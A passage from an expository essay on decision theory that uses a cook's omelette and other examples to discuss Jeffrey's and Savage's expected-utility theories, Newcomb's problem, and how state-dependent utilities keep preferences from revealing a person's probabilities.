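Here *P*(*S* | *A*) is the probability of *S* given *A*. For the exam, the formula gives −2 and 1 directly from the original two columns. Briggs notes that Jeffrey's formula agrees with Savage's if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts and each combination of act and state has exactly one outcome. The omelette example meets both conditions as long as the cook's choice gives him no evidence about whether the egg is rotten.

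Jeffrey's formula also gives the same answer however we divide up the possibilities. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this partition invariance and holds that every reasonable theory of choice must have it. Since the cook ranks propositions, he can ask how welcome the news of a six-egg omelette would be without ever having to consider a six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg.

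The price is that preferences may no longer determine probabilities. Briggs gives the example of a noise at the door, which could be the mail carrier with a bill or a letter, or else a bill collector or a friend in person. Two quite different sets of numbers fit the same preferences:

| | Bill | Letter | Collector | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, version 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
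| Utility, version 1 | −4 | 4 | −8 | 10 |
| Probability, version 2 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| Utility, version 2 | −5.25 | 3.5 | −14 | 7 |

The collector is more probable than the friend in version 1 but less probable in version 2, and we cannot determine from preferences alone which version is right. This problem arises whenever utilities have an upper or lower limit. Joyce thinks it can be worked around, and Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds out Prediction*, points to a related theorem by Richard Bradley that yields unique probabilities.

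### News and causes

Causal decision theorists object that Jeffrey's formula treats an act as good even when it is merely a sign of something good. Suppose that studying has no effect on the exam, but that conscientious people tend to both study and pass. The probabilities of passing given each act could still be 0.3 and 0.8, so Jeffrey's formula would still rank studying higher, even though its only effect would be missing the festival.

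The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A closed box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to also take a second box, which contains $1,000. In Briggs's version the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. Jeffrey's formula gives $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Savage's formula gives $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both, if the states are the possible contents of the closed box and each is equally likely. Causal theorists take both boxes because the contents are already fixed.

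Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, say that a rational person considers what would happen if they performed each act, and weights each result by the probability that the act would lead to it. The three-column table does this calculation for the original exam. If studying has no effect, only "pass either way" and "fail either way" have positive probability, and skipping rightly dominates. Dorst reports their test for causal independence, under which a state is independent of a choice between two acts if it would hold under both acts or under neither. The condition of the sixth egg meets this test, but the exam result in the original example does not.

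So the causal theorists return to something close to Savage's framework, with states defined by what each act would bring about. Schipper reports that Gibbard and Harper credit Jeffrey himself with the idea of such states, and Jeffrey's 1977 paper on the omelette cites an early version of their work.

Jeffrey later questioned whether Newcomb's problem is a real decision problem. He argues that in a real decision, the probability of each result given each act stays fixed while the person makes up their mind, and only the probabilities of the acts change. Newcomb's problem also fixes the probability of each act given each state. Together these probabilities determine the probability of the act, which leaves nothing to decide. He compares it to a smoker who believes that a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Such a smoker, he says, is trying to discover a choice that the gene has already determined.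 Joyce agrees with the causal theorists about which acts to choose, but argues that nobody can formulate their theory properly without Jeffrey's account of desire.

### Can the cook predict his own choice?

Savage's theory gives probabilities only to sets of states. Each state is compatible with every act, so "the cook uses the saucer" is not a set of states and has no probability. "The cook eats an omelette" has none either. For this reason, Briggs sees no good way for Savage to express in terms of probability the requirement that states be independent of acts.

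Savage's framework assigns no probabilities to a person's own acts, and some philosophers welcome this. Wolfgang Spohn thinks it absurd to give a subjective probability to something entirely under one's own control. Elliott disagrees, because someone who nearly always chooses coffee over herbal tea can be confident today of choosing coffee tomorrow, and equally confident afterwards of having chosen it. On Spohn's view, that confidence would have to vanish at the moment of choice and then come back. Elliott concludes that Savage's probabilities leave out many of the things people have beliefs about, as do those in most later theories that treat acts as functions.

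Jeffrey's theory can include these beliefs, but Elliott doubts that it can fully replace Savage's. Preferences in Jeffrey's theory are attitudes to propositions, such as preferring a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one, and a person may never be able to act on them. Savage wanted to find out what people believe from what they would choose, and most of the preferences in Jeffrey's theory are not choices.

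## What if the value of a consequence depends on the state?

The cook's choices among Savage's bets show what he believes only if the prize is worth the same to him whether the sixth egg is good or rotten. Savage saw that many ordinary prizes do not meet this condition.

### The bathing suit and the swim

In his example, a person is going on a picnic with friends and can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. He would rather have the bathing suit, but if he learned that the picnic would not be near water, he would prefer the racket. If owning the suit and owning the racket count as consequences, he violates P3, because learning something about the state would reverse his preference between them.

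Savage replies that buying the suit or the racket is an act, not a consequence, and what comes of it depends on where the picnic is. The real consequences are things like "a refreshing swim with friends", or sitting on the beach "twiddling a brand-new tennis racket" while the friends swim. The person prefers the swim, and finding out where the picnic is doesn't change that. Savage thinks P3 will hold if we carry this analysis far enough.

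Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane object in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that consequences of this kind cannot occur in every state. A person can own a bathing suit anywhere, but he can't have a refreshing swim where there is no water. Savage's theory still requires him to rank the constant act that gives him that swim in every state.

The omelette involves the same trade-off. If we call the result of throwing the egg away "five-egg omelette", throwing it away is a constant act. But the value of that omelette then depends on the state. In the fictitious utilities used earlier, it is 7 if the sixth egg was good and 8 if it was rotten. If we follow Savage and include the wasted egg in the consequence, each consequence has a single value, but none of the acts is constant. The more finely we describe consequences, the more likely P3 is to hold, but the harder it is to imagine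 constant acts.

### A bet on an operation

The economist Robert Aumann put a harder case to Savage in a letter of 8 January 1971, which Jacques Drèze later printed in his *Essays on Economic Decisions under Uncertainty* (1987). A man loves his wife very much, but she is gravely ill and needs a dangerous operation. He thinks she has an even chance of surviving it. He can bet either on her survival or on a coin landing heads, with a prize of $100 if he wins. He may well prefer to bet on her survival, because $100 would be almost worthless to him if she died. By Savage's definition, her survival is then more probable to him than heads, although he believes the two are equally likely.

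Suppose that $100 has a utility of 1 for him if she lives and 0.25 if she dies. The bet on her survival has an expected utility of 0.5, and the bet on the coin has 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.3125. A bet on a chance event unrelated to the operation would match the bet on her survival only if the event had a probability of 0.8. Savage's method would therefore assign him a probability of 0.8 for her survival instead of 0.5.

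Aumann objected that nothing in this example counts as a consequence in Savage's sense, because the value of everything in it depends on whether she lives or dies.

According to Baccelli's *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), Savage defended himself much as he had with the picnic. He would describe the consequence as "$100, and the operation has failed" rather than just "$100". This requires a constant act that gives the man $100 and a successful operation even in the states where the operation fails. Savage was willing to talk this way. He told Aumann that he would not mind being hanged as long as it did not damage his health or reputation, and conceded that this might sound grotesque.

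The subtitle of *States and Contingencies: How to Understand Savage without Anyone Being Hanged* (Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues, 2020) alludes to the remark. The paper distinguishes states, which resolve all uncertainty, from contingencies, which need not. We can observe a person's preferences among acts defined on contingencies, at least in principle. States and contingencies coincide in simple situations, but in harder ones the analyst has to give up either the full detail of states or the ability to observe preferences.

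Baccelli also objects to Savage's defence because, if we may always write the state into the consequence, no preference could violate P3 or P4, and they would no longer be postulates that a person might reject. Yet economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health.

### Four husbands

Baccelli develops Aumann's example by making the husband, Mr Smith, a surgeon. His wife wants his expert opinion before she decides whether to have the operation, so she needs to know what he believes, not just how he will bet.

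Suppose that *x* dollars have a utility of *x* for him if she lives. Baccelli considers four ways in which her death might change this:

| If she died, he would … | Utility of *x* dollars if she dies | His probability that she lives | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| become more cautious | √*x* | 1/2 | the answer varies with the prize |
| renounce worldly things | −*x* | 2/3 | her death is less probable than an impossible event |
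| stop caring about anything | constant | 1/2 | she is certain to live |
| enjoy everything half as much | *x*/2 | 1/2 | the probability that she lives is 2/3 |

The cautious husband violates P4, because his preference between two bets depends on the size of the prize. One bet pays if his wife dies, and the other pays if an event occurs that has a probability of 0.1 and can happen only if she lives. For a prize of $100 he prefers the second bet, since 0.1 × 100 = 10 and 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a prize of $9 he prefers the first, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. The ascetic husband satisfies P4 but violates P3, because he prefers more money to less overall but less to more if she dies.

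Anyone who studied enough of these two husbands' bets could discover that something was wrong. The other two husbands satisfy all seven postulates, so their bets look exactly like those of a man with different beliefs whose utilities do not depend on the state.

### Two probabilities for one egg

The same thing can happen to the cook. Suppose his probability that the sixth egg is good is 0.6. Now triple all his utilities in the "rotten" column and divide the probability of "rotten" by three. The two probabilities become 0.6 and 0.133, which add up to only 0.733, so we divide both by 0.733 to make them add up to 1:

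| Act | Good (0.6) | Rotten (0.4) | Expected utility | Good (0.82) | Rotten (0.18) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 8.18 |
| Break into saucer | 9 | 7 | 8.2 | 9 | 21 | 11.18 |
| Throw away | 7 | 8 | 7.4 | 7 | 24 | 10.09 |

The saucer is still best and the bowl still worst. Every expected utility has gone up by the same factor, 1/0.733, so the ranking of all possible acts is unchanged.

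This works for any positive factors. Let *a*(*s*) be the factor for state *s*. Then

*P*(*s*) × *U*(*x*, *s*) = [*P*(*s*)/*a*(*s*)] × [*a*(*s*) × *U*(*x*, *s*)],

where *U*(*x*, *s*) is the utility of consequence *x* in state *s*. An act's expected utility is a sum of such products, so it stays the same until we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, and rescaling affects every act equally. (In Savage's own framework, where each single state has probability zero, we would apply the factors to events such as "the egg is rotten".)

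This doesn't contradict Savage's theorem. He proves that only one probability fits a person's preferences if the utility of each consequence is the same in every state. The omelette table meets this condition under both descriptions, because no consequence appears in both columns. If we added a prize that the cook could receive in either state, such as a dollar, only one of the two descriptions could give it the same utility in both. But the cook's preferences don't show that a dollar really is worth the same to him in both states.

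Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that if nobody regards either state of the egg as virtually impossible, we can describe every cook as having a probability of 0.5 that it is good, and put all the differences between them into their state-dependent utilities. We can't even infer a probability of zero from preferences, since a person who thinks a state impossible behaves like one who would not care about anything in that state. We can infer only that a non-null event has a probability above 0 and that a null event has a probability below 1.

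The two descriptions differ less about the cook's desires than about his beliefs. If the egg is rotten, the first description makes the saucer 7 units better than the bowl, and throwing the egg away 1 unit better than the saucer. In the second description, the differences are 21 and 3. Both the ranking of the consequences and the ratio of the differences are the same. Baccelli argues that this is all most decision theorists want from a measure of utility, at least within states that are not null.

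### Dollars and yen

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane show that the choice of a constant prize need not be obvious, even with money. In their example, a dollar is worth 100, 125 or 150 yen, depending on which of three states holds. Suppose a person is indifferent among three bets that each pay a dollar in a different state, and that utility is proportional to the number of dollars won. If a dollar has the same value in every state, each state has a probability of 1/3.

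The same person can also bet for a prize of 100 yen, which is worth $1 in the first state, $0.80 in the second and about $0.67 in the third, so the person prefers to bet on the first. If 100 yen has the same value in every state, the probabilities are in the ratio 1 : 0.8 : 0.67, or 0.405, 0.324 and 0.270.

Both sets of probabilities come from the same preferences, and both times the utility is independent of the state, as Savage requires. They differ only in which currency we treat as having constant value. A fixed sum of dollars and a fixed sum of yen cannot both keep their value when the exchange rate changes, and we cannot tell from the person's choices which of them does, if either.

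### When a small world gives the wrong probability

Savage had already recognized this problem in 1954, in his analysis of small worlds. He imagines a man called Jones choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. The value of these options depends on what else happens, though we would normally treat each as a settled consequence. The convertible is worth more if Jones arranges a long vacation somewhere warm, and he would regret buying either car if someone in his family fell ill and he needed the money. Savage concludes that a consequence is "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated".

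Savage's formal account starts with a "grand world", whose states settle everything that matters to the person. Each small-world state is a group of these states, just as each state of the brown egg is a group of states of the dozen. We also treat some grand-world acts as small-world consequences. "Owning the convertible", for example, is a function that assigns different experiences to different grand-world states, but in the small world it is a prize.

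Savage then asks when the small world satisfies the seven postulates. With finitely many prizes, P1, P2 and P7 carry over from the grand world, and the other four need checking. If all seven hold, he calls the small world a *pseudo-microcosm*. It is a real *microcosm* only if it also gives the same probabilities and utilities as the grand world. Savage was surprised to find that the utilities always agree, because a prize's expected utility in the grand world serves as its utility in the small one, but the probabilities may differ.

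Let *h* be a better prize and *g* a worse one. The probability that the small world gives to an event *B* is

*Q*(*B*) = *P*(*B*) × (expected advantage of *h* over *g* given *B*) / (expected advantage of *h* over *g* overall),

where *P* is the grand-world probability. If *h* beats *g* by more than usual when *B* happens, *Q* is too high.

Suppose the cook bets for a fresh egg. It is worth 1 to him if the sixth egg is good and 2 if it is rotten, when he is an egg short. Winning nothing is worth 0. If his true probability of "rotten" is 0.4, his bets suggest

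(0.4 × 2) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2) = 0.8/1.4 ≈ 0.57.

His bets suggest that he thinks the egg is probably rotten, although he thinks it is probably good. This does no harm if he uses the 0.57 probability of "rotten" only to predict his own bets for fresh eggs, but using a probability inferred this way to decide about the omelette can lead him to the wrong choice. If his true probability of "good" were 0.45, the same bets would suggest 0.29. Using 0.29 with the original utilities, he would throw the egg away when he should use the saucer.

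The two probabilities agree if the advantage of *h* over *g* is the same on average whatever event occurs. Savage found no way to check this "without taking the grand world much too seriously". Two prizes that are constant in the grand world, one better than the other, would be enough, but he admitted that this idea relies on the grand world too. He was more confident about lotteries, because the number on a ticket drawn from a drum normally affects a person's life only through the prize. The same is true of coin tosses, but not of an egg the cook wants for breakfast, which is why the two-egg bet includes an exchange for two good eggs.

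Savage thought we were unlikely to be misled by a pseudo-microcosm, but he considered the lack of a practical test a reason for caution. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane argue that his problem is the same as the currency problem, since different acts count as constant in the small world and the grand world. But in Savage's problem the grand world provides a correct answer to compare with the small world's. If the value of the grand world's own consequences varies with the state, there is no larger world to provide one.

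### What the remedies assume

The simplest remedy is to treat state-independence as a convention. Of all the probabilities that fit a person's preferences, we agree to use the one that goes with a state-independent utility. It normally predicts the person's choices as well as any of the others. The convention doesn't help Mrs Smith, because she would mistake a probability chosen by convention for a surgeon's opinion. It also works only when the preferences satisfy P3 and P4, so it can't be applied to the first two husbands.

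Another option is to give up on probabilities. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, drop P4 and represent preferences by adding up a value for each consequence in each state, without dividing that value into a probability and a utility. For the cook, the saucer would contribute 5.4 if the egg is good and 2.8 if it is rotten, with no need to decide whether 2.8 is 0.4 × 7 or some other product. A person can still learn from new information by ignoring the values for states that it rules out. But this approach means no longer trying to find out what the person believes.

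Drèze tried to recover beliefs by considering people who can influence which state occurs. How hard someone works to bring about a state is evidence of how much he values it, apart from how probable he thinks it is. But such influence also makes ordinary bets harder to interpret. An archer who will receive $100 for missing a target can miss on purpose, so his willingness to take the bet is little evidence of how confident he is in his aim. Baccelli objects that many people have no influence over the events we want to ask them about. Mr Smith, for example, cannot affect how the operation turns out, and the cook cannot make a rotten egg good.

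The remaining remedy is to ask about hypothetical situations in which the probabilities are given. We could ask the cook to compare two prospects. In one, the egg is certainly rotten and he has a five-egg omelette. In the other, there is an 80 per cent chance that the egg is good and he has a six-egg omelette, and a 20 per cent chance that the egg is rotten and he has no omelette. His answer depends only on his utilities, not on his own beliefs about the egg. If he is indifferent, the five-egg omelette has a utility of 8 on the original scale. If its utility were 24, he would prefer it even to a six-egg omelette for certain.

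Once we know the utilities, we can divide them out of his actual preferences to get the probabilities. If the egg is rotten, the saucer is 7 units better than the bowl, and on a suitable scale this difference adds 2.8 to the saucer's expected utility. The probability of "rotten" is therefore 2.8/7 = 0.4.

Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proved a theorem of this kind in 1983, but they compared only hypothetical lotteries that all gave the states the same fixed probabilities. The beliefs they derived depended on those probabilities. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (2016), a revised version of a 1980 working paper, Karni and Schmeidler allow comparisons between lotteries with different probabilities, which makes the person's own probabilities unique. They assume that the hypothetical and actual preferences agree within each state. Schervish, Seidenfeld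 and Kadane proved a similar theorem in 1990, using imaginary acts in which a separate experiment determines both the prize and the state.

This method works for the cautious, ascetic and half-hearted husbands. It cannot find the probabilities of the husband who would stop caring about anything, but it can show that his indifference comes from his desires and not from a belief that his wife is certain to live.

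Its main drawback is that it relies on choices nobody could ever face. Mr Smith would have to rank "$100, and the operation has succeeded" against "$0, and the operation has failed", as if he could choose whether his wife lives. Each of these situations is possible, unlike Savage's constant acts, but the choice between them is not. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must rely on such preferences if the person has no influence over the events. If he is right, Mrs Smith cannot work out her husband's opinion from his bets alone. She will have to ask him questions whose answers she could never check against his choices, and Savage wanted to avoid relying on such answers.
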